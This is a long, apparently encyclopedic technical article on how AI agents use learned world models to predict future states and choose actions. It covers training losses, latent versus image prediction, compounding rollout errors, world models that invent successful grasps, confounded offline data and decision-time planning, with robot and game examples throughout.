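# Internal foresight: how AI agents predict future states and use the predictions to choose actions

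## What it means for an agent to act on predicted futures

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions that affect its environment. Robot arms, programs that play video games and language models that operate a web browser are all agents. Many agents use a neural network to map each observation directly to an action. Some researchers propose that the agent instead first predict what it will observe, or what state the world will be in, and then use that prediction to choose an action. Such a prediction is called foresight when the agent makes it before acting. The idea has roots in psychology and control engineering, and it has been an active area of AI research since about 2018, first in games and robotics and more recently in language-model agents.

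Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full cup across a table, past a wine glass in its way. A reactive policy is a rule that outputs an action without first predicting what will follow. In this case, it maps the camera image to a motor command many times a second. If engineers trained it on demonstrations in which people steered the arm around glasses, the arm will probably go around this one too, even if nothing in the policy's computation represents a glass falling over. An agent with foresight considers sliding the cup straight across and predicts the camera image one second ahead, which shows the glass on its side. It then considers lifting the cup over the glass, predicts that the glass will stay upright, and chooses that movement. Someone watching only the arm might not notice any difference between the two agents.

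### The loop and its terms

Both versions of the arm operate in the same loop. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay by World Labs, a company that builds such models, describes a loop in which the agent acts, the action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives an observation and acts again. The state is a complete description of the world at a given moment, down to every position and velocity. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives. For the arm, the state includes how full the cup is and what stands behind it, but the camera's pixels may show neither. A goal specifies which states the agent should bring about, in this case the cup on the far side and the glass upright.

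*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes the loop in mathematical notation. At time t the environment is in state sₜ and the agent takes action aₜ. The next state follows the probability distribution P*(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), and the agent receives an observation oₜ that depends on sₜ but doesn't reveal all of it. The agent has no direct access to P*, so it uses a world model instead, which predicts the next state or observation from the current one and an action. Researchers call a chain of these predictions, in which each predicted state is used to predict the next, a rollout. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) uses "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment and "rollout" for what the model generates, a useful distinction because the two are easily confused.

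A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into actions. A reactive policy is usually written p(a | s), the probability of each action given the state, where s is in practice the agent's estimate of the state. A policy guided by foresight is p(a | s, ŝ′), where ŝ′ is a predicted future.

These two formulas are closer than they look. The agent computes ŝ′ from s, so averaging over all the predictions it might produce gives back an ordinary mapping from state to action:

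p(a | s) = Σ p(a | s, ŝ′) p(ŝ′ | s), summed over ŝ′.

In principle, a reactive agent could behave identically to any agent with foresight, although it might be far harder to train. The two differ internally, in whether they predict future states before choosing an action. Good behaviour in familiar situations therefore cannot establish that an agent uses foresight. To establish that, researchers have to examine the intermediate step where the prediction would occur, or alter that step and observe the effect on the action.

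The field has no settled definition of "world model". World Labs includes "planners", systems that take an observation and a goal and output an action. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a policy qualifies only if it explicitly models future states, observations or outcomes. A reward model does not qualify by itself, because it scores a situation without modelling how the situation changes, and neither does an inverse model, which works out the action needed to reach a desired state. The narrower definition seems better, because under the broader one a purely reactive policy could count as a world model, and the contrast between the two robot arms would disappear.

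### A prediction is not a plan

An agent can plan without foresight. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) define foresight as the ability to anticipate how the environment will evolve, and explicitly distinguish it from generating plans to achieve a goal. Their example is a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke. The plan is sensible and the robot can carry it out, but the wind then blows loose papers into a spill and spreads the mess. The robot had made no prediction about the papers. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey covering both software agents and robots, makes the same distinction between two stages of processing. Its "Anticipate" stage outputs a set of plausible future states, and its "Plan" stage ranks candidate actions by those futures.

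"Grip, lift, swing right, lower" is a plan for moving the cup, but it doesn't mention the glass. An agent that predicts "the glass will tip over" still needs a goal to decide what to do. A robot testing whether glasses are shatterproof, for example, would have reason to slide the cup straight across. To tell a plan from a prediction, one can ask whether an observation could contradict the text or image. A list of steps may make no claim about the world that an observation could contradict. This matters for language-model agents because they readily produce long, fluent plans, which may contain no predictions.

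### From Craik's model to learned ones

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking is a kind of modelling. He argued that a person translates external events into symbols, derives other symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. The result resembles what the physical process would have produced, but takes far less effort to reach. For example, an engineer can work out that a bridge will bear a train without building test bridges and running trains across them. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of outside reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

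Two further points in Craik's chapter still apply to today's systems. The first is that a model need not look like the thing it models. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys and levers, looked nothing like a tide but combined oscillations as tides do. The second is that every working model is an analogy that must break down somewhere, because it has properties the real process lacks or is missing some of the real ones.

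Control engineers were using predictive models of this kind by the 1950s, and around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined model learning, planning and acting in a single reinforcement learning system. The current use of the term "world model" owes much to *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). The paper's agent for a car-racing game had three parts. A vision network compressed each frame into 32 numbers. A memory network took those numbers, the action and its own hidden state (a running summary of what had happened so far) and predicted a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. A controller with only 867 parameters chose the steering, acceleration and braking.

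When the controller received only the compressed frame, it averaged 632 ± 251 over 100 random tracks, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. When it also received the memory network's hidden state, it averaged 906 ± 21, above the 900 required to solve the game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the gain to the information about the future in the hidden state, and they stress that the agent did not need to roll out hypothetical scenarios. But some of the improvement may come from memory alone, because the hidden state also summarises the past, including how fast the car is moving, which a single frame does not show.

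LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) gave predicted futures a more central role. It describes an agent with two modes. In Mode-1, a policy module computes an action directly from the estimated state. In Mode-2, an "actor" module proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the state after each one, and a cost module adds up how undesirable those states are. The actor then revises the sequence to lower the total, sends the first action or first few to the motors, and the cycle starts again. Dawid and LeCun's *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) likens the procedure to model-predictive control, an established engineering method, except that the agent learns its world model. *Understanding World or Predicting Future?* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the proposals of 2018 and 2022 to illustrate a division in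 the field between models that researchers value for representing the world compactly and models they value for predicting what comes next.

### Prediction in training and prediction at the moment of action

Mode-2 takes a lot of computation because it runs the world model many times for every decision. LeCun therefore suggests letting the agent work out good actions in Mode-2 and then training the Mode-1 policy to reproduce them. This deliberately produces the reactive twin, an agent whose policy was shaped by predictions but which can move the arm without making any.

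Robotics researchers take a related approach with world action models, which are robot policies trained to predict future video and actions together. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), a tutorial, describes a design in which video prediction provides an additional training signal and engineers remove the video branch before deploying the robot. This saves considerable computation because, as *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) explains, the video branch handles far more data than the action branch each time the robot chooses its next few movements. Supporters of the leanest designs hold that predicting the future is useful during training but unnecessary afterwards. Others, including the developers of a system called Faster-WAM, argue that conditioning actions on a predicted future at run time makes a robot more robust when its surroundings change.

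The definitions don't settle this dispute, and the answer may well differ from task to task. Wang and colleagues judge that some recent systems benefit mostly from being trained to predict, rather than from imagining futures while they act. Such a robot makes no predictions while acting, so its success is evidence that prediction is good training, not that foresight helps it choose actions.

### The world as its own model

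Rodney Brooks is the best-known opponent of internal models in robotics. In his 1991 paper "Intelligence without Representation", he argued that a robot does better to use the world as its own model, because the world is always up to date and complete, and the robot can consult it by looking. He built robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, each connecting sensors to motors without a central model. A 2020 retrospective with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his complaint that traditional AI expected a one-to-one correspondence between things in the world and entries in the agent's representation. It also quotes his later protest that critics had taken him to reject representation altogether, so his target was narrower than the title suggests. Under his approach, the arm in the cup example would move slowly, watch the gap, and veer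 off whenever the gap became too small.

Recent experiments with three games support Brooks on one point, that an agent does better by looking at the world than by imagining it. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) presents Agima, a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the result, and uses that image as input when it proposes the next action. The experiments varied how many moves Agima made between looks at the real game. In Pacman, it succeeded in 84% of trials when it saw the real screen after every move, and in 37% when it made five moves at a time using only its own generated images. The figures were 62% and 40% in a maze task, and 47% and 40% in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. But a version of the model trained to output five moves without generating any images did worse still, succeeding in 1% of trials in Pacman, 23% in the maze task and 2%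 in Sokoban.

Foresight appears useful when observing the result of an action takes many resources or happens too late. In Sokoban, a single push can leave a box where no later move will free it, and an agent that doesn't predict this sees the mistake only after making it. Similarly, an arm that checks the glass on the table only after touching it may find it already broken.

### When a prediction explicitly guides an action

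An agent may contain a prediction that doesn't meaningfully guide it. A prediction explicitly guides an agent only if it exists before the action, a person can read it, and it causes the action.

Purely reactive policies and world action models whose video branch has been removed don't act on predicted futures, because they make no prediction. A prediction doesn't have to be readable, though. Many world models predict in a latent state, a compressed numerical description that people can't interpret without a decoder to turn it back into an image or text. LeCun's proposed world model, for example, predicts in an abstract representation space. Like Kelvin's pulleys, such a model can work well without resembling what it represents. Wang and colleagues write that predicted images can be inspected but may use the model's capacity on texture and lighting, whereas latent predictions make planning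 efficient but hide the structure that determines whether a predicted future is physically plausible.

Causation is the easiest condition to overlook. A robot could show its operator a convincing video of the next few seconds while a separate part of the network computed the movement and ignored the video entirely. The way to find out is to change the prediction and see whether the action changes, and the developers of Agima did this. They let the agent play with five moves between looks and replaced its generated images, leaving everything else alone:

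| Images the agent received | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own predictions | 40% | 37% | 40% |
| Blank gray images | 1% | 0% | 8% |
| The last real screen, repeated | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| The true result of each proposed move | 43% | 81% | 69% |

The collapse with blank images is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that never saw gray frames in training might fail on them for that reason alone. The bottom row is stronger evidence. More accurate images led to better play, by a wide margin in Pacman and the maze, which would be hard to explain if the agent were ignoring their content. The test is still limited, because in this version of Agima the image of a move's result comes after the agent has proposed the move, so it can influence later moves but not the one it depicts.

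Advocates of foresight make three claims for it. One is that it improves performance, meaning that agents succeed at more tasks or need less experience to learn them. Predictions could do this even if nobody can read them. A fair comparison with direct execution has to count the extra computation that prediction and search use, and *Agentic Robotics* (2026) recommends that researchers report it. Access to a good simulator does not guarantee a gain, and when Qian and colleagues offered agents an accurate one, most did no better.

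Another claim is that foresight makes behaviour more goal-directed, meaning that an agent's behaviour changes when its goal or the expected outcomes of its actions change. Oh reasons that an agent can take on a new goal without relearning the dynamics if it learns how the world works separately from what it should do. The arm's world model, for example, would work just as well for knocking the glass over. However, designers can also give a reactive policy its goal as an input, so the ability to switch goals is not by itself a sign of foresight.

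The remaining claim is that foresight makes behaviour easier to interpret. A person who can inspect the predicted future might learn why the agent chose an action, or stop a robot arm before it moves. This is the most demanding claim because it requires all three conditions at once. If the prediction is readable but has no effect on the action, it will mislead anyone who relies on it.

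## How an agent learns to predict what its actions will do

An agent needs a world model for foresight. Programmers can write an exact one for chess, because the rules determine what each move does to the board, but nobody can write rules that turn a camera image of a cluttered table and a motor command into the next image. Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a learned dynamics model, on records of what happened when a robot, a game-playing program or a person acted. The model's mistakes depend heavily on which actions the records contain and on what the training procedure counts as an error.

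### From recorded experience to a prediction

Each record holds an observation, the action that followed and the next observation. For the robot arm, that might be a camera image, the command "move two centimetres right" and the image a quarter of a second later. The network receives the observation and the action, and outputs a probability for each possible next observation. A training program then adjusts the network's parameters, written φ, to reduce a prediction loss. A common choice is the negative log-likelihood:

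L(φ) = −Σ ln p_φ(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ), summed over the recorded steps.

The loss is high when the network gave a low probability to what happened. The program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times on different records.

Suppose the records include 100 times when the arm brushed a wine glass in much the same way, and the glass fell 70 of those times. A model that gives a fall the probability p has a loss of −70 ln p − 30 ln(1 − p) on these records. The loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is about 61. A model that gave a fall a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of about 139, because of the 30 times the glass stayed up. Training therefore moves the model's predictions toward the frequencies in the records, and the model learns a distribution over next states.

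A different loss can produce a different prediction from the same records. Suppose the records contain 70 images of a fallen glass and 30 of an upright one, and the model has to output a single image. If the loss is the squared difference between its pixels and the real ones, the best output is the average of all 100 images. That average would show a faint upright glass superimposed on a fallen one, a scene that never occurs.

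### Keeping track of what the camera does not show

The formula above uses only the latest observation, which may not show how full the cup is, even though that makes a large difference to what happens when the arm stops suddenly. To predict well, the agent has to keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action aₜ and observation oₜ₊₁, the correct new belief is

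bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ P(oₜ₊₁ | s′) · Σ P*(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s), summed over s.

The sum updates the old belief to account for the action's effects. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to states that make the new observation more likely.

Suppose a robot arm starts by assigning equal probability to a cup being full or empty. It lifts the cup, and the motor draws a high current, which happens in 90% of lifts with a full cup and 20% of lifts with an empty one. The probability that the cup is full rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. If a sudden stop spills a full cup 60% of the time, the agent should now predict about a 49% chance that stopping suddenly will cause a spill. If it had forgotten the lift, it would still predict 30%.

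A real scene has too many possible states for an agent to list. Most systems instead update a hidden state at each step, as Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing agent does. The hidden state is not guaranteed to match the correct belief, because training preserves information about the past only to the extent that doing so improves predictions on the records.

*CST-WM* (Hu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that follows a moving person, who may disappear behind an obstacle. Its world model uses no history of earlier views, so it has to infer the person's motion from a single frame. It also can't keep track of someone who stays hidden for longer than the ten steps it looks ahead.

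### Predicting images

Researchers have to decide what the model should predict about the next moment. If the action is sliding the cup straight toward the glass, one model might output a video of the glass falling, and another a long list of numbers that represents the same event. A language model might output the sentence "The cup hits the glass and the glass falls over", while a game-playing agent's model might output only a low expected score.

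Many current models that predict images learn by removing noise, a method known as diffusion. During training, the program mixes the real next frame Z with random noise ε:

Z̃ = √γ · Z + √(1 − γ) · ε,

where γ close to 1 leaves the frame almost clean and γ close to 0 leaves almost nothing but noise. The network receives Z̃ along with the current situation and the action, and learns to estimate the noise. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it in stages. Different starting noise leads to different futures, so this kind of model represents its distribution through the samples it generates and never states a probability. Hu and colleagues use this method, although like many others they apply it to a compressed version of each frame to save computation.

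A person can read a predicted image more easily than any other kind of prediction about a physical scene. The image shows where a glass is and whether it is upright, even if nobody asked about the glass. It does not show weight, grip force or anything out of view. A single video shows one possible future but not how likely it is, so to estimate the chance that the glass falls, an operator would have to generate many videos and count how often it does.

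### Predicting latent states

The best-known design for predicting latent states instead of images is the recurrent state-space model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, use it in DreamerV3, an agent that learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings and was the first to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without human demonstrations. Its world model has six parts:

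| Part | Equation | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) | Updates the memory using the last latent state and action |
| Encoder | zₜ ~ q(zₜ \| hₜ, xₜ) | Turns the new observation xₜ into a latent state |
| Dynamics predictor | ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ \| hₜ) | Predicts that latent state without the observation |
| Reward predictor | r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Predicts the reward |
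| Continue predictor | ĉₜ ~ p(ĉₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Predicts whether the episode goes on |
| Decoder | x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ \| hₜ, zₜ) | Reconstructs the observation |

The sign ~ means the model draws a random sample. The memory h has no randomness of its own and carries information forward, while z represents what is uncertain at each step. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the model's ability to forecast a distribution over futures to this separation.

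While the agent is acting, the encoder uses each observation to produce z. A rollout has no observations, so the dynamics predictor supplies ẑ instead. The sequence model combines ẑ with the next action to update h, and the cycle repeats. Given only five frames and a full list of actions, DreamerV3 predicted the next 45 frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot.

Training minimises the sum of three losses, L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep. L_pred is the negative log-likelihood of the real observation, reward and continuation. The other two both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far apart the encoder's and the dynamics predictor's distributions for z are. L_dyn trains the predictor to match the encoder, and L_rep trains the encoder to make its latent states easier to predict.

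Making latent states easy to predict can strip them of information, because the easiest state to predict is one that never changes and contains no information. Reconstructing the observation counteracts this, since the decoder can't redraw a glass that the latent state has left out. Hafner and colleagues also switch off L_dyn and L_rep whenever they fall below about 1.44 bits, so that training concentrates on the prediction loss once the latent states are predictable enough.

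A person can use the decoder to turn any predicted latent state into an image. But the part of DreamerV3 that chooses actions receives h and z, not the decoded image, so information that doesn't appear in the image could still influence the action.

Joint-embedding prediction removes the decoder. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model whose encoder and predictor were first trained on about 22 million videos and images. The developers hid patches of each video and trained the predictor to output the encoder's representation of the missing patches instead of their pixels. Without a reconstruction loss, the encoder could give the same output for every input. To prevent this, the developers computed the target representations with a slowly changing copy of the encoder and did not let the loss adjust those targets directly.

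In a second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The predictor receives the representation of the current frame, the arm's position and the action, which is seven numbers that describe how the gripper moves, turns and closes. It outputs a representation of the next frame, and the loss is the sum of the absolute differences between this output and the real frame's representation. These "latent" representations are meant to be easier to predict than the image, although they are larger. Each has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers, or about 360,000, compared with 197,000 in the original colour image.

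This predictor gives a single answer, not a distribution. If a glass falls on 70 of 100 similar occasions, the answer with the lowest absolute error is the representation of a fallen glass, which doesn't show that the glass stayed up on the other 30.

People can't read the predicted representation, but they can test whether it leads to the right movement. The developers gave the predictor an image of a goal that the arm could reach by moving 0.1 units along one axis. For each possible movement, they measured how close the predicted representation was to the goal's. The closest match was a movement in the right direction but only about half as long as needed. They also had to try several camera positions by hand, because when the robot's base is out of view, the image doesn't show which way the arm's axes point, and the predictions may be wrong.

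The same paper compares this approach with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Choosing one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2's predictor and four minutes with Cosmos, even though V-JEPA 2 considered ten times as many candidates. The robot succeeded in picking up a cup and placing it somewhere else in 80% of trials with V-JEPA 2 and in none with Cosmos. These results are better evidence about speed than about accuracy, because each model had ten trials and the two differ in much more than what they predict.

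### Predicting text

A language model can serve as a dynamics model when the observations and actions are in text, as they often are for an agent that operates a web browser. It predicts the description of the next state one word or word fragment at a time, and the probability of the whole description is the product

p(w₁ … wₙ | o, a) = Π p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁, o, a).

Anyone can read the result, and it can include facts that no camera shows, such as "the payment is still pending".

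Predictions written as text have two weaknesses. First, the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same event. "The glass tips over" and "the wine glass falls" count as different outputs, so neither one's probability is the probability that the glass falls. Second, a description can leave things out. The sentence "the cup reaches the far side of the table" doesn't mention the glass, so a reader can't tell whether the model predicted that the glass would stay upright or predicted nothing about it. A video of the cup's movement has to show the glass either standing or lying down.

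### Predicting only rewards and values

A model can also do without a description of the scene. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, which combined superhuman play in three board games with the best results of its time on Atari video games. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, explain how it works. One network turns the current observation into a latent state z⁰. A dynamics network g takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the next latent state and the reward u. A prediction network f outputs a probability for each possible move, π, and a value v, the total reward the agent can expect from there on:

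(zᵏ⁺¹, uᵏ) = g(zᵏ, aₜ₊ₖ) and (πᵏ, vᵏ) = f(zᵏ).

The training program takes a stretch of real play and feeds its actions through g for several steps. It then compares u with the reward the agent received, π with how often the agent's search tried each move, and v with the sum of the next few real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. The loss doesn't compare predicted latent states with later observations, so the latent state doesn't have to represent the board.

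Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supply a theory of why this can be enough. In reinforcement learning, a Bellman update revises the value of a state using the reward that comes next and the value of the state after that:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Here the policy π chooses a, the model determines s′, and γ is now a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. For example, one model might predict that the glass will fall to the left and another that it will fall to the right. If a fallen glass is equally bad on either side, both models give the same update, and an agent would choose the same actions with either. Grimm and colleagues argue that a network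 with limited capacity should use it for distinctions that affect value.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) extends the idea from single updates to the long-run value of each policy. According to He and colleagues, it also shows that a simplified version of MuZero's loss sets an upper limit on how far the model can be from value equivalence. In practice, MuZero's models don't achieve value equivalence. He and colleagues trained agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, and measured how well each agent's model predicted the rewards from the agent's own behaviour. The errors were close to zero one or two steps ahead but grew steadily with the number of steps, even within the range used in training.

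A person can see from such a model how good each action looks and which moves the agent favours, but not why. If the expected score for sliding the cup is low, they can't tell from the score that the glass is the reason. The model may also be of little use for a new goal. If the designers later want the glass to fall to the left, a model that never had to distinguish left from right can't help. Oh argues that an agent can reuse what it knows about the world when its goal changes. This works for models that predict what will happen, but much less well for models that predict only how good the outcome will be for one goal.

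### How small errors add up

In a rollout, each prediction becomes the input for the next, so mistakes accumulate. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that 20 steps in a row are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per step, it is about 82%. To get 20 steps right nine times out of ten, a model needs about 99.5% accuracy per step.

Real errors aren't independent, and they vary in size. For a quantity like the cup's position, suppose each prediction adds an error of up to ε, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor K. After n steps, the error is at most

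ε (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

With ε at one millimetre and 20 steps, this comes to 20 millimetres if K is 1, about 57 if K is 1.1, and just under 9 if K is 0.9. K is below 1 when small differences shrink, for example when the arm pushes the cup into a corner and it ends up in the same place wherever it started. K is above 1 for a glass about to tip, where a difference of a millimetre determines whether it falls. A long rollout can therefore be reliable for only some parts of a scene.

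Another problem with feeding predictions back in is that a network trained only on real frames may handle its own slightly wrong predictions badly. V-JEPA 2 addresses this by adding a second loss, which trains the predictor to predict two steps ahead using its own output as input. It still lists accumulating errors as a limit on long-range planning.

### Predicted successes that did not happen

A rollout can look convincing and still be wrong about whether an action will succeed, which is what an agent most needs to know. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and misses it. Given the same starting image and motor commands, a world model generated a video in which the gripper picks the fruit up.

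Their benchmark compares such predictions with what really happened. It contains 335 recordings of robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers, most of them about two minutes long. In the recordings of people doing these tasks or operating the robots, about 40% of the attempts fail. For every attempt, a vision-language model checks whether the final predicted frame matches a description of the real result, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper". Duan and colleagues tested seven models, five of them on robots. On human-operated recordings of one robot, the AgiBot G2, the scores out of 100 were:

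| Model | Correct outcomes, first 30 seconds | Correct outcomes, whole recording | Correct positions, whole recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.5 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 37.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 18.1 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 25.3 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 29.4 |

These scores are low. About 60% of the attempts succeed, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding might score roughly 60 for outcomes without predicting anything. Over whole recordings, only GE-Sim 2.0 reached that level. The scores don't show how often a model invented a success, because they also reflect successes it turned into failures and objects it lost track of.

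The models predicted the robot's own movements much better than the movements of objects. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm position and 45.4 for object position, and every model on every robot showed the same pattern. The motor commands largely determine where the arm goes, while the objects' movements depend on contact, friction and a few millimetres of clearance. In one example, the predicted arm closely follows the real one as it closes a drawer, but the drawer in the prediction stays open. A smooth, accurate-looking arm is therefore poor evidence that the rest of the predicted video is right.

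Errors of this kind can make a robot look safer than it is. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies inside seven world models and compared the results with runs of the same policies in a conventional simulator or on a real robot. They made small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, and selected pairs of conditions where a policy succeeded less often in one than in the other. In one set of simulated tasks, the world models understated this drop in 95.2% of cases. Someone who relied on their predictions would often have missed the point at which the policy stopped working.

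Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, attribute invented successes to the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model is trained on many examples of a gripper closing and lifting an object, but few of a gripper closing and lifting nothing. Including some failures may not be enough to correct this, since about 20% of the attempts in Duan and colleagues' own AgiBot training set were failed or clumsy.

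DreamTrue adds a second stage of training. Its developers altered recorded movements so that the gripper would end up somewhere else, and had the world model generate videos of the altered movements. No real video of these movements exists, but some mistakes are visible without one, such as an object that rises although the gripper missed it. People labelled defects in about 45,000 generated videos. The developers then trained a second model to recognise those defects and used reinforcement learning to train the world model to produce fewer of them.

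On 160 altered movements, the number of videos in which people found a defective interaction fell from 77 to 10. The method thus brought DreamTrue about level with the best existing model, GE-Sim 2.0, which had 12. The measure doesn't count videos that look natural but predict the wrong outcome, such as a successful grasp when the real gripper would have narrowly missed the fruit.

A test in a simulator gives more direct evidence because the true outcomes are available. The world models predicted the results of 240 action sequences from four robot policies. For a policy that never succeeds, a line fitted to the baseline's predictions implied a success rate of about 9%, while DreamTrue's line implied a rate close to zero. The average error in the predicted success rate was 12.9 percentage points for the baseline and 7.1 for DreamTrue.

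### Why choosing requires predictions for untried actions

To choose between sliding the cup and lifting it, an agent has to predict the result of each from the same starting point, but any record shows the result of only one. Oh uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between "seeing", what usually follows when someone takes an action, and "doing", what would follow if the agent took it. A model can predict the first correctly and still be badly wrong about the second.

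Imagine 1,000 recorded movements by human operators. A glass stood in the way in 500 of them, and the operators moved slowly in 450 of those and fast in 50. The path was clear in the other 500, and they moved slowly in 50 of those and fast in 450. When a glass is in the way, slow movements knock it over 10% of the time and fast ones 50%. Overall, 45 of the 500 slow movements therefore knocked over a glass, compared with 25 of the 500 fast ones.

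If the model's camera can't see the glass, the best possible predictions from these records are a 9% risk of an accident for slow movements and 5% for fast ones, so an agent that wants to avoid accidents will move fast. If it always does so, it will have an accident in 25% of movements, compared with 5% if it always moved slowly. The predictions are correct for the records, but slow movements had more accidents there because people slow down near glasses, so the predictions don't show the effect of slowing down.

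A camera that showed the glass would remove this problem, because the model could compare slow and fast movements in the same situation. But the model would have only 50 examples of a fast movement near a glass. If the operators had always been careful, it would have none, and its prediction would be a guess based on other situations.

Hu and colleagues found the first problem in their person-following robot. In the recordings, the robot turned toward its target whenever the target drifted out of view. A model can learn from these recordings that turning goes together with seeing the target, instead of learning how a turn changes the view. They therefore built a model in which an action can affect the internal representation of the target only by moving the robot. The movement changes the predicted view, which determines whether the target is visible.

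They compared this model with a version that lacked the restriction. On recorded actions, the unrestricted version was slightly better at predicting whether the target would be visible eight steps later, scoring 0.701 against 0.675, where 0.5 is chance. They then ran the same 32 action sequences from each of 500 saved situations in a simulator and checked how accurately each model ranked the sequences. The unrestricted version was clearly worse, with a rank correlation of 0.55 against 0.68. It also found a lost target in only 61% of cases, against 76% for the restricted model.

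The experiment shows that a better fit to the records doesn't guarantee better choices. It doesn't show that a better fit makes choices worse, because the difference on recorded actions is small and was reversed one step ahead. The DreamTrue results also suggest that there is no such guarantee. Before its second stage of training, DreamTrue reproduced recorded videos more accurately than GE-Sim 2.0, but it had more than six times as many defective interactions under altered movements.

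An agent that gathers its own experience can try the actions it is unsure about, but this improves its predictions only for the actions it tries. In a study by He and colleagues, MuZero's predictions were least accurate for the action sequences the agent was least likely to take. When they removed the learned preferences that steer its search toward familiar moves, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three environments. The same unguided search could still find good actions when it used an exact model of the environment.

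## Choosing an action by comparing predicted outcomes

An agent with a world model can predict the results of several actions and take the one with the best predicted result. Researchers call this decision-time planning. It is the most direct use of foresight, because the predictions determine which action the agent takes. An error that makes an action look better than it is can therefore lead the agent to choose it.

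### The planning loop

A planning agent repeats five steps:

1. It proposes several candidate sequences of actions.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model to produce a rollout.
3. It scores each rollout by how well the predicted future meets the goal.
4. It carries out the first action, or the first few, of the best sequence.
5. It observes what really happened and starts again.

For a sequence of H actions, a typical score is

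J(a₁, …, a_H) = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂_H + v̂(ŝ_H),

where r̂ₖ is the reward the model predicts for step k, ŝ_H is the last predicted state, and v̂ estimates how much reward will follow after that. The agent looks for the sequence with the highest J. Some planners leave out v̂, and others ignore the rewards along the way and measure only how close ŝ_H is to a goal state.

Suppose the designers of the cup-carrying arm award 10 points if the cup reaches the far side, and subtract 20 if the wine glass falls and 1 for every second the movement takes. The agent considers three movements:

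| Candidate | Cup arrives | Glass falls | Time | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slide straight across | 100% | 70% | 1 s | 10 − 14 − 1 = −5 |
| Slide around the glass | 95% | 10% | 3 s | 9.5 − 2 − 3 = 4.5 |
| Lift over the glass | 90% | 2% | 2 s | 9 − 0.4 − 2 = 6.6 |

The arm starts to lift. A quarter of a second later, the camera shows that the arm has risen less than the model predicted, because the cup is heavy. From this new position, the model predicts a 25% chance that lifting will knock the glass over, which lowers the score for lifting to 9 − 5 − 2 = 2. Going around still scores about 4.5, so the arm changes course. If it had followed the whole original plan without updating it, it would have kept lifting.

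Replanning also limits compounding errors. As *MA-WAM* (2026) explains, each new rollout starts from a real observation, so errors accumulate only within one short prediction.

Three candidates are easy to compare, but the number of possible sequences grows with each step. With five possible moves at each step, there are almost ten million sequences of ten moves. A robot arm can move any distance in any direction, so a planner can't list all its options. Planners therefore differ mostly in how they search the possible sequences.

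### Searching over continuous movements

Robotics researchers first planned with predicted images in the 2010s. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to Deep Visual Foresight, which predicted the pixels that would follow from a robot's actions and used them in a planning loop like the one above. Its successor, Visual Foresight, added training data that robots gathered without human labels, and replanned repeatedly. A later system, PlaNet, predicted latent states instead, so the planner did not have to produce an image for every candidate.

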